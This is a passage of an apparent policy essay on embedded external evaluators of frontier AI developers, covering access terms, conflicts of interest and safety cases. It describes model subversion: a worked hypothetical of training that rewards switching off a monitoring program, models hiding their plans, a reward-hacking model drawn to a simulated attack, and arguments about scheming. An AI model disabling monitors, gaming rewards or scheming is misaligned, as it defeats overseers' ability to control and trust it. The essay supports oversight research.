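6. **What should they publish?** Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions and a statement of whether these affect the conclusions.
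7. **Where should serious concerns go?** To a named senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to government if those fail.

They argue for a continuous presence because a developer's systems change quickly. A company might deploy a new model internally, give it more tools and change its monitoring in the months between two reviews. Short visits can also end before the evaluators understand what they are looking at. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, the planned two days on site grew to six. Even then, they couldn't query the model involved, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

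A permanent team would cost both sides more, and some of the benefit might be lost. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move delicate discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. They also propose that a developer give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request for access. That would help a reviewer tell whether the developer is protecting a legitimate secret or hiding something embarrassing, although the reviewer would still have to take some reasons on trust.

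A shorter list appears in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It sets five conditions. Evaluators must be independent of the company and control what they write. Companies should host several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose disagreements. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and free to communicate with the company's board. They need protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Their access should match that of the senior employees who assess the same risks.

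OpenAI meets some of these conditions. It has brought in four organisations, and Transluce can take its concerns directly to the board's committee. The restrictions on conversation are harder to reconcile with the letter's demand for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". The ban on publishing results about internal models also goes beyond the redactions the letter allows to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

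Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in a personal capacity in September. Two months later, Transluce accepted access that fell well short of what the letter called for. Transluce was open about this, and some access was probably better than none. But the episode suggests that evaluators can't yet insist on conditions their own leaders consider the minimum.

### How Apollo would test a claim

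A reviewer with good access terms still has to turn that access into findings. Apollo takes the claims that a developer's safety argument depends on and looks for evidence that would verify or falsify them. Developers often set out such arguments in a safety case, a structured explanation of why a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI describes the embedded assessments as complementing its safety cases.

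At OpenAI, Apollo Research will examine four claims about subversion, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses to mean a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

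The first claim, "Training did not incentivize subversion," is false if some part of training gave a model a higher score for undermining its controls than for leaving them alone. Apollo Research, in a separate argument for assessing whole training runs, lists the evidence that could show this: checkpoints from different points in the run, records of what the model did, the tasks and reward signals, and the developer's response to warning signs. The pilot was only announced in November and has not yet reached a verdict, but an invented case shows how the steps fit together.

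Suppose Apollo gives the same set of tasks to three checkpoints of a model. The earliest switches off a monitoring program in 1% of attempts, the middle one in 8% and the last in 1%. A test of the finished model would find almost nothing wrong. But the behaviour may only have become harder to see, because a model can stop writing out its plans or learn to phrase them innocently.

Apollo would then search the training data used between the first two checkpoints. It might find programming tasks in which the monitor slowed the model down, so switching it off earned a better score. To check that this was the cause, Apollo could compare scores between attempts that disabled the monitor and attempts that left it running. If the attempts that disabled it consistently scored higher, the claim would be false for that training run.

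An OpenAI engineer might explain that the team later noticed the problem and repaired the tasks. Under its terms, Apollo couldn't publish this on the engineer's word alone. OpenAI would have to confirm it formally, or Apollo would have to verify it independently, perhaps from records of training changes. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. None of this would make the original claim correct, but it would affect how worried readers should be.

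The claim that training didn't encourage subversion is much harder to confirm than to refute. Finding one group of tasks that rewarded subversion is enough to refute it, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. If 20 of a run's 10,000 training tasks reward subversion, a reviewer who examines 200 tasks at random would miss all 20 about two-thirds of the time. Examining 1,000 would reduce that chance to about one in eight.

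Even those odds assume that the reviewer recognises a bad task on sight and that the sample is random. OpenAI has promised Apollo "relevant" training data and "selected" checkpoints. If OpenAI does the selecting, nobody can calculate the odds. Apollo could then honestly conclude at most that it found no such incentive in the material it examined.

### Why access is not evidence

In September, soon after the companies made their promises, the think tank Brookings published an objection. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states its thesis in its title and examines how to ensure that giving evaluators access produces useful results. A reviewer with access still needs a question, a method of answering it, and a standard for deciding whether the answer is good enough.

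Reviewers can take their questions from Apollo's four claims, but finding adequate methods is a bigger problem. Developers already have full access to their models, and their own methods can still fail. Anthropic has a model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus" that pursues high scores at the expense of its intended task. Charnock and colleagues report that the company's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An embedded evaluator who relied on the same tests would also have missed the misalignment.

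Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has made the related point that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability is especially important for embedded work because so few people can check it. If a second team could run the same procedure on the same checkpoints and get the same result, readers would need to trust the first team's judgement less.

Standards for judging what reviewers find are even scarcer. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. An exact figure still would not have settled what Anthropic should do, because nobody has agreed on how fast is too fast. Apollo's fourth claim similarly lacks an agreed threshold. If monitors caught 95% of subversive reasoning in tests, OpenAI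 might reasonably call it detectable, while Apollo might just as reasonably worry about the other 5%.

Access is still useful despite this objection. Without access, Apollo could not test its first claim, and METR would probably not have found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring. But the objection means that access closes the gap only on questions the developer knows how to answer. On other questions, an embedded reviewer may understand a model as well as its developer does and still have no firm basis for overruling a decision to release it. Agreeing on a standard before the assessment begins would help, since the developer could not then relax it after seeing the result.

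### Whether closeness erodes distance

The same features that make embedded evaluation informative also bring reviewers closer to the people they are judging. A reviewer learns how a system works partly by having lunch with the engineer who built it, and may then find it harder to write that the engineer's work is inadequate. Kwak described this effect among financial regulators as cultural capture.

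Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The two financial conditions are straightforward, but operational independence is harder to combine with embedding, because embedded reviewers use the company's laptops, work in its offices and need its permission to see anything.

Charnock and colleagues think long-term closeness is a real but manageable risk. They suggest rotating evaluators between reviews, imposing a cooling-off period before an evaluator can take a job with the developer, and having colleagues who don't work at the company periodically review the findings. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

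Rotating reviewers means that each newcomer has to learn the company's systems from scratch. METR's experience in March suggests that this may be tolerable for some work, since one person found serious flaws within three weeks, long before anyone could have settled in at the company. Other work depends on remembering what happened before. A reviewer who has followed four training runs may notice that a company keeps explaining away the same warning sign, while a newcomer would hear the explanation for the first time and might find it convincing.

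Review by colleagues outside the company would preserve that memory while adding some distance from the developer. But they could judge the findings properly only if they could see the evidence, much of which the developer will not allow off its premises.

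## The view that reviewers chosen by developers are not independent

Colleagues outside the company can correct an embedded evaluator who has grown too friendly with its engineers, but only if the evaluator's organisation is itself independent. Some critics doubt that any reviewer picked by a developer can be independent. They expect a developer that can choose freely to pick people who share its friends, donors or outlook, and who know it could replace them. Such a reviewer might understand a model's dangers well and still not press the developer about them.

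### The charges against METR

Gyges set out the case against METR in September 2026, soon after Amodei named it as an example of an embedded evaluator. The main objection concerns friendships. Accountants would normally consider a colleague conflicted if the colleague had lived with or dated people at the client, and it would also matter if the colleague's managers had a similar history with the client's managers. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to turn down Anthropic as a client by that standard.

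Two charges about money add to the objection that Anthropic could revoke METR's access. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which the companies measure and bill the use of their models. Gyges sees little difference between accepting millions of dollars' worth of tokens and accepting money, because tokens are the main thing these companies sell. Gyges also traces some donations to METR back to investors in Anthropic.

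Gyges declines to call any of this capture, on the grounds that METR was never independent in the first place.

METR's own disclosures support much of the factual case. In a passage Gyges quotes, METR wrote that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. This confirms that the ties exist, but not how close they are for the people who assess Anthropic. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

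On its website, METR acknowledges using "significant free tokens" from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. It also says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Both statements hold only if free tokens don't count as funding. The tokens seem fairly harmless when METR uses them to test the provider's own model, because charging METR would only make scrutiny more expensive. Free tokens for METR's general research are more concerning, since METR would otherwise have to buy them and the company could stop providing them. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, once listed this kind of ongoing access among the "conflicting incentives" METR faces. METR's website doesn't give the tokens' dollar value, so readers can't use it to check Gyges's estimate of millions.

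The charge about donors concerns Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Gyges describes it as the main source of charitable money for work on AI, and its main funders as investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but says METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

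METR's list of donors includes neither Coefficient Giving nor RAND, but it ends with "many others", so it doesn't confirm the grant or rule it out. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) mentions RAND only as an organisation doing parallel work on AI evaluation.

METR also has more direct links to Anthropic's investors. In *Anthropic raises $124 million to build more reliable, general AI systems* (2021), Anthropic named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor in its first large funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Moskovitz is one of Coefficient Giving's main funders, so his investment supports that part of Gyges's account. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR thanks both organisations on its website. This doesn't show what the investors still own, or that any of them has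 tried to influence METR. But Gyges's general claim, that people who put money into Anthropic also help to fund its reviewer, holds up even without the RAND grant.

METR has become stricter about donations from individual employees of AI companies. Barnes had written that METR was open to such donations, provided the donors weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, though the ban does not mention investors.

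### METR's answer

METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses the ones it can't remove. To decide which conflicts matter, its policy has staff write down the full details of any possible conflict and ask whether, if METR published them, a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) attacks METR and its peers, which he thinks would fail METR's test. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that set up evaluators, and staff who move between all three. He asks how people would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. The comparison is a little unfair to donors such as Tallinn, who has spent years warning about the dangers of AI. But it does expose a gap in METR's test, which covers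 only the conflicts of the staff working on an assessment. A donor's shares or a shared office affect everyone at METR, so taking one person off the assessment would not help.

METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish that. Still, the disagreement was fairly comfortable, because the two agreed on the overall level of risk. If METR ever concludes that a model is too dangerous to release, that will be a much harder test of its independence.

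Gyges also blames METR for letting Amodei compare it to a banking regulator. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying earlier that it had not meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability", and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots. Gyges could reasonably reply that METR has since accepted a much bigger role. But a lack of formal authority is not evidence of bias, and Gyges's accusation that Amodei was lying to sabotage regulation goes well beyond what the facts about friends and donors show.

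### Too close to industry or too close to effective altruism

The other complaint in Curi's report is about evaluators' ties to effective altruism, which are a different kind of loyalty. A reviewer who is too fond of Anthropic would presumably understate the dangers of its models, but one who already expects a catastrophe might overstate them.

The two complaints often concern the same people, and Bak-Coleman makes both. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives also see the existing safety groups as too closely tied to the top companies. She describes two alternatives they might turn to. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. That would replace the existing conflicts of interest with new ones, because each reviewer would have a commercial reason to find fault and a chance to learn a rival's secrets. A former Trump adviser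 proposed bringing in John Carmack, a celebrated programmer, but one person would struggle to review every developer.

Readers who suspect a reviewer of bias can give more weight to findings that go against that bias. METR's conclusion that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low is more convincing if its staff are too worried about AI, while its suggestion that the models had crossed a warning threshold is more convincing if they are too friendly with Anthropic. But readers have to know which way the reviewer leans, and METR's critics disagree about that.

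### Influence without a fee

None of the charges against METR involves a fee, and experts on AI policy were already worried about less direct forms of influence in 2024. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of how the industry might capture American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers pay attention to, and 13 mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence research through funding and similar ties, and nine mentioned control over information. Seven mentioned the industry's high status, and seven mentioned its influence over the media.

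These numbers reflect what 17 people thought was happening and don't measure how often it happened or how well it worked. The study was about lawmakers and officials, and the interviews took place before any developer had embedded evaluators. Still, three of the channels have rough equivalents in the dispute over METR: free tokens support research, developers control what a reviewer sees, and a reviewer may admire the people at a famous company. Wei and colleagues recommended independent funding for the field, which would reduce reliance on free tokens but wouldn't change how reviewers feel about the people at these companies.

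The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the open letter on embedding, has tried to define what independence requires. Its standard, AEF-1, comes with a checklist that METR has used in its reports. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) searched the standard for loopholes and found several. One is that someone negotiating for a job at the developer could truthfully deny working there.

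The standard bars the company under review from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Goodfire, one of the four organisations assessing OpenAI, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman adds that nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If the stake did affect Goodfire's judgement, it would presumably make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, a bias that people who complain about friendly reviewers tend to overlook.

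The two main professional societies for American cardiologists have a stricter rule for writing guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could copy this rule by letting an employee with a conflict of interest explain a technical point but not sign off on the conclusion.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it can't stop the hope of future access from affecting a current evaluation. A disclosure rule could fix the problem with donors fairly easily, but the hope of future access is much harder to remove, because evaluators can infer that a harsh report might end their access even if the developer never threatens them.

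### What happens when the audited firm pays

Some evaluators do take fees; Anthropic, for example, is paying Accenture to embed evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends fees, arguing that evaluators should receive fair compensation and that their field should model itself on larger, established industries. Fees let a reviewer hire people without first persuading a donor, but they may also give it a reason to keep the client happy.

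The best causal evidence on this view comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Many of the more polluting plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative with the regulator's help in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In a two-year experiment, they randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

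The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the plant.
3. Independent engineers returned to take a second measurement for a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' measurements.

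Engineers also visited plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system reduced that rate by about 80%, to roughly 6%.

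Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a lack of skill doesn't explain most of their earlier errors. Plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop relative to how widely plants differed. The worst polluters made most of the reduction.

Back-checks can deter dishonesty even when most readings aren't checked. With a 20% chance of a back-check on each reading, an auditor who files five false readings has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of a back-check on at least one. Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, the experiment can't cleanly show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

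Credit ratings offer a narrower test of whether payment affects judgment. Standard & Poor's, which rates how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, used to charge the investors who read its ratings. In 1974 it started charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's before the switch, but afterwards its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, because the agency could expect larger fees or the bonds were of lower quality.

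Higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, since Standard & Poor's might have been too strict before. But that doesn't easily explain why ratings rose mainly for bonds that gave the agency more reason to please the issuer.

### What an AI reviewer can't borrow from Gujarat

The amount of soot coming out of a chimney has a true value that a second engineer can measure. That is why back-checks worked and why the researchers could say how often auditors gave a false pass. Parts of an AI review can be checked in a similar way. If an evaluator reports that a model completed 12% of a set of hacking tasks, another team could run the same tasks on the same saved copy of the model. The result might differ slightly, because models don't always answer the same way, but a large gap would need explaining.

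A conclusion that catastrophic risk is low is different, because a second team could offer only another judgement. METR found that much of the evidence behind its assessment of Anthropic's research could be interpreted in several ways. A reviewer could always choose the interpretation that suited the company without stating anything false, and perhaps without noticing the pattern. Nobody could calculate a rate of false passes for such conclusions, so we can't tell how METR would compare with an auditor in Gujarat.

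Auditors in Gujarat could also take their own readings at a plant's chimney. A reviewer of a frontier model needs the developer's help to see most of what matters, and paying reviewers from a central pool wouldn't change that. Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close, which gave plants a reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly. No official in the United States has similar power over a frontier developer, so even an honest report might change nothing.

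Random assignment depends on having enough reviewers to choose from. If only three organisations can review a frontier model, and all three share donors and friends with its developer, choosing one at random does little to make the review independent.

The experiment's findings apply most directly when a company selects and pays its reviewer, as Anthropic does with Accenture. They apply less directly to METR, which receives no fee. It seems plausible that METR wants continued access as much as an auditor in Gujarat wanted next year's contract, but nobody has tested this in an experiment.

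### Proposals to change who chooses and who pays

The FRONTIER Act's plan to license private verifiers would leave most of this arrangement in place. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than officials do and that competition will keep their standards high and current. Connecticut is trying the same approach in a pilot that allows the state to approve up to five verifiers. A similar California bill, SB 813, failed this year.

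AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out the problem that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers, who would therefore compete for developers' business. The auditors in Gujarat had competed for clients too, and that hadn't made them honest. A licence could still help if the government revoked it often enough for verifiers to fear losing it more than losing a client. But officials would have to recognise a bad audit to do that, and the case for private verifiers rests partly on officials' lack of expertise.

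The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a more direct answer to the conflict, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from participating companies and assign an auditor to each audit. This comes closest to the Gujarat system, since a developer could neither choose its reviewer nor stop paying one it disliked. But the fee would be voluntary, so a developer that feared a bad result could stay out. The memo also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which could expose the clearinghouse to political pressure.

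AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that judged a developer's risks too kindly would have to pay for some of the resulting harm. No other proposal penalizes leniency so directly, but the insurer's incentive to be strict weakens for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million, so it has little financial reason to worry about the other 99%. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have pending requests with governments to exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that some would rather not cover them.

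Brundage and colleagues focus on the terms of an audit. They would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, standardise contracts so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor, and impose cooling-off periods on people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them. The paper's authors include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would have to follow these rules themselves. They bring useful experience but also have an obvious interest in rules they can meet.

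| Proposal | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act | Usually the developer | The developer | Reviewers with no recognised qualifications | Competition for developers' business |
| Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | The clearinghouse | Participating companies, through a common fee | The developer's control over appointment and pay | Developers that stay out; political pressure |
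| Mandatory insurance (AI Frontiers) | The insurer assesses the risk itself | The developer, through its premiums | The lack of any penalty for leniency | Losses too large for the insurer to cover |
| Disclosure and standard terms (Brundage and colleagues) | The developer | The developer, until someone finds a better model | Hidden conflicts and shopping for lenient auditors | Dependence on the client |

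Stricter limits on fees, shares and repeat work could reduce that dependence. A reviewer that could earn no more than, say, a tenth of its income from one developer could survive losing that client. This rule wouldn't affect METR, which charges developers nothing. A ban on owning shares in the developer would stop an evaluator from profiting from its own favorable review, but wouldn't cover a donor's shares unless it explicitly included them. Limiting repeat assignments would weaken the hope of being invited back, but would also lose experience, as rotating evaluators does.

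None of these measures would do much about friendships. They also mostly leave out the part of the Gujarat system that caught auditors out, a second measurement by somebody else. Brundage and colleagues come closest by proposing an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could withdraw accreditation from a poor auditor. If it also repeated a random share of auditors' tests, it could catch false results much as the engineers in Gujarat did. But it would need people who could run tests on frontier models and had no ties to the auditors or the developers, and it might struggle to find them because the research community is so small.

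## The view that a reviewer can overrule without equal knowledge

Few people can test frontier models and also have no ties to the companies that build them. How much that shortage matters depends on how much a reviewer needs to know. On one view, a reviewer can know far less than the developer and still be right to overrule it if the developer has to prove that its model is safe, because the reviewer then only has to judge whether the proof is good enough.

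A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If reviewers had to prove that a model was dangerous, they would need their own account of how it works, and they would usually lose to the people who built it. When the developer has to prove safety instead, a reviewer can object that all the tests were in English without knowing how the model would behave in Chinese. Because the developer knows more, it is reasonable to expect it to fill that gap. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss can do much the same by withholding approval until the subordinate has ruled out a harmful option.

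### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

The best-known example comes from American drug regulation. By 1960, manufacturers had to provide evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it, according to a profile of Frances Kelsey by the FDA, the federal drug regulator. On September 12 of that year, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that West Germans could buy without a prescription. The application included glowing reports from Europe. The historian Cheryl Warsh (2018) writes that the agency considered it routine and gave it to Kelsey, its newest medical officer.

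Kelsey was one of seven full-time and four part-time staff who reviewed every new drug application, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). She also knew nothing about what was happening in Europe. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* reports that an employee of the drug's German maker had given samples to his pregnant wife, and that their daughter was born without ears in 1956.

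Kelsey had taught pharmacology, practised medicine and reviewed papers for the American Medical Association, so she knew what good evidence looked like. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that she noticed Merrell relied on testimonials where it should have had clinical data. Her husband, a government pharmacologist, called one section "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon". He also objected to a claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose, saying that this was true of no other substance.

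At the end of the sixty-day review period, Kelsey asked Merrell for "better evidence". She thought Merrell hadn't shown that thalidomide was safe, though she didn't necessarily think it was unsafe. When the company sent more studies, she rejected them as flawed and insufficient.

In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking the drug. Merrell had never mentioned this side effect, and later claimed not to have known about it, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Kelsey asked for more information and further proof of safety. By May she was also worried about the drug's use in pregnancy, as KevinMD's *how one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) recounts, and in September she told Merrell that it might affect a fetus. She had no data showing that it did, and nobody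 had studied its use in pregnancy.

Merrell complained to Kelsey's superiors and pressed for a decision in time for Christmas sales. It also brought a paid expert to a meeting that September, according to MDDUS's *Saving Marilyn*. The expert, Louis Lasagna of Johns Hopkins University, was a respected researcher who had run one of the few clinical trials of thalidomide. He probably knew more about testing the drug than Kelsey did, but his expertise couldn't replace studies that Merrell had not done.

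The company withdrew its application after it became clear that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Kelsey did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous, because the lack of evidence that it was safe was enough reason to refuse approval.

She had some advantages that AI reviewers lack. Merrell couldn't sell the drug until the agency was satisfied, and while she waited, doctors abroad were discovering the harm it did. A frontier model often launches in many countries at once, and a model used only inside its developer produces no reports from outsiders. Waiting also did little harm, since thalidomide was only a sleeping pill. And one famous success can't show how often reviewers delay safe products.

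### What a fallible reviewer's objection is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how often a reviewer can be wrong and still be worth obeying. Suppose one in ten of a developer's proposed releases is unsafe, but the developer believes they are all safe. A reviewer objects to 60% of the unsafe releases and 10% of the safe ones.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed releases are unsafe. The reviewer objects to 60 of the unsafe releases and 90 of the safe ones, so a release the reviewer objects to has a 40% chance of being unsafe (60 ÷ 150). The reviewer clears the other 850, of which 40 are unsafe, so a cleared release has a 4.7% chance of being unsafe (40 ÷ 850).

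Stopping may be the right decision even if the developer is correct that most of this reviewer's objections are mistaken. After an objection, going ahead is a mistake 40% of the time and stopping is a mistake 60% of the time. If a wrongful release does harm *R* and a wrongful delay does harm *D*, stopping is better when 0.4 × *R* is greater than 0.6 × *D*, or when a wrongful release does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrongful delay.

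Without a reviewer, the chance of danger would be 10%, and stopping would make sense only if a wrongful release were more than nine times as harmful as a wrongful delay. After a clearance, that threshold rises to about 20 times. So if a wrongful release is between 1.5 and 20 times as harmful, the best policy is to follow this rather unreliable reviewer's recommendation. Above 20 times, a clearance isn't enough, and the developer should have to produce stronger evidence before going ahead.

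Now suppose the developer filters the evidence, so that the reviewer sees fewer warning signs and objects to only 30% of unsafe releases, but still to 10% of safe ones. The chance that a release is unsafe is then 25% after an objection and 8.0% after a clearance. Stopping a release after an objection is right only if a wrongful release does more than three times as much harm as a wrongful delay.

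Suppose instead that the reviewer sees everything but is captured, and withholds half of all objections, correct or not. The chance of danger is still 40% after an objection, but it is now 7.6% after a clearance.

| Invented case | Danger after an objection | Danger after a clearance | Unsafe releases cleared, per 1,000 proposed | Safe releases objected to, per 1,000 proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
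| Honest reviewer, full evidence | 40% | 4.7% | 40 | 90 |
| Honest reviewer, filtered evidence | 25% | 8.0% | 70 | 90 |
| Captured reviewer, full evidence | 40% | 7.6% | 70 | 45 |

The weight of an objection depends on how much more often the reviewer objects to unsafe releases than to safe ones. With full evidence, the honest reviewer objects to 60% of unsafe releases and 10% of safe ones, a ratio of six. Filtering the evidence cuts the ratio to three. The captured reviewer objects to 30% of unsafe releases and 5% of safe ones, so the ratio is still six. Missing information therefore weakens both objections and clearances, while this kind of capture weakens only clearances.

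Capture is therefore hard to spot by checking only whether the reviewer's objections were justified. The captured reviewer would rate as highly as the honest one, despite letting through 70 unsafe releases instead of 40. To detect the difference, someone would have to re-examine some of the clearances, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they took second measurements at plants that auditors had passed.

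Capture can take worse forms. For example, a reviewer who withheld half of the well-founded objections but made all the mistaken ones would produce the same figures as filtered evidence. Nobody knows the real numbers for any reviewer of frontier AI, not even the most basic one, the share of proposed releases that are unsafe.

### Safety cases and their reviewers

The example assumes that a reviewer can distinguish safe releases from unsafe ones better than chance. For AI, the usual proposal is that the developer writes a safety case and the reviewer looks for faults in it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The setting matters because a model that is safe as a chatbot might not be safe with control of a company's servers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026)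 traces the method to the nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted it.

Other papers sketch particular safety arguments for AI. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks, in which the developer tries to show that the model can't do serious harm. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025) relies on safeguards that should hold even if the model works against them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) considers what tests could establish about models that secretly pursue their own aims.

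A reviewer looks for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt some step of the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes several rounds of this search, with third parties doing the last one and the developer revising its case after each. The paper mentions an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. It also cites experts who warn that a safety case could become a "box-checking exercise" without thorough outside evaluation.

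One of the few detailed outside reviews of an AI safety case concerns Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2025 the company published an argument that this model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Its tests indicated that Gemini lacked these abilities.

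*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who had much less to work with than an embedded evaluator. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, and some had never worked on a safety case before. They relied on published material and had little contact with Google DeepMind, but they still found several important problems.

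Google DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. The reviewers answered with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its losses fall short of the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe financial harm. The company might also reply that its argument was about deliberate sabotage. But a model attempting sabotage could presumably make a harmful change that looked like an honest mistake.

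The reviewers also found that the company hadn't defined "severe harm", and hadn't made clear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory or which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it. They thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use.

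None of these objections required knowing more about Gemini than its developer did. The reviewers noted that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analysis, much as Kelsey did with Merrell. But they were unsure whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had meant it only as research, and a company can accept an objection to a research paper much more easily than one that delays a product.

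### Proofs that a computer can check

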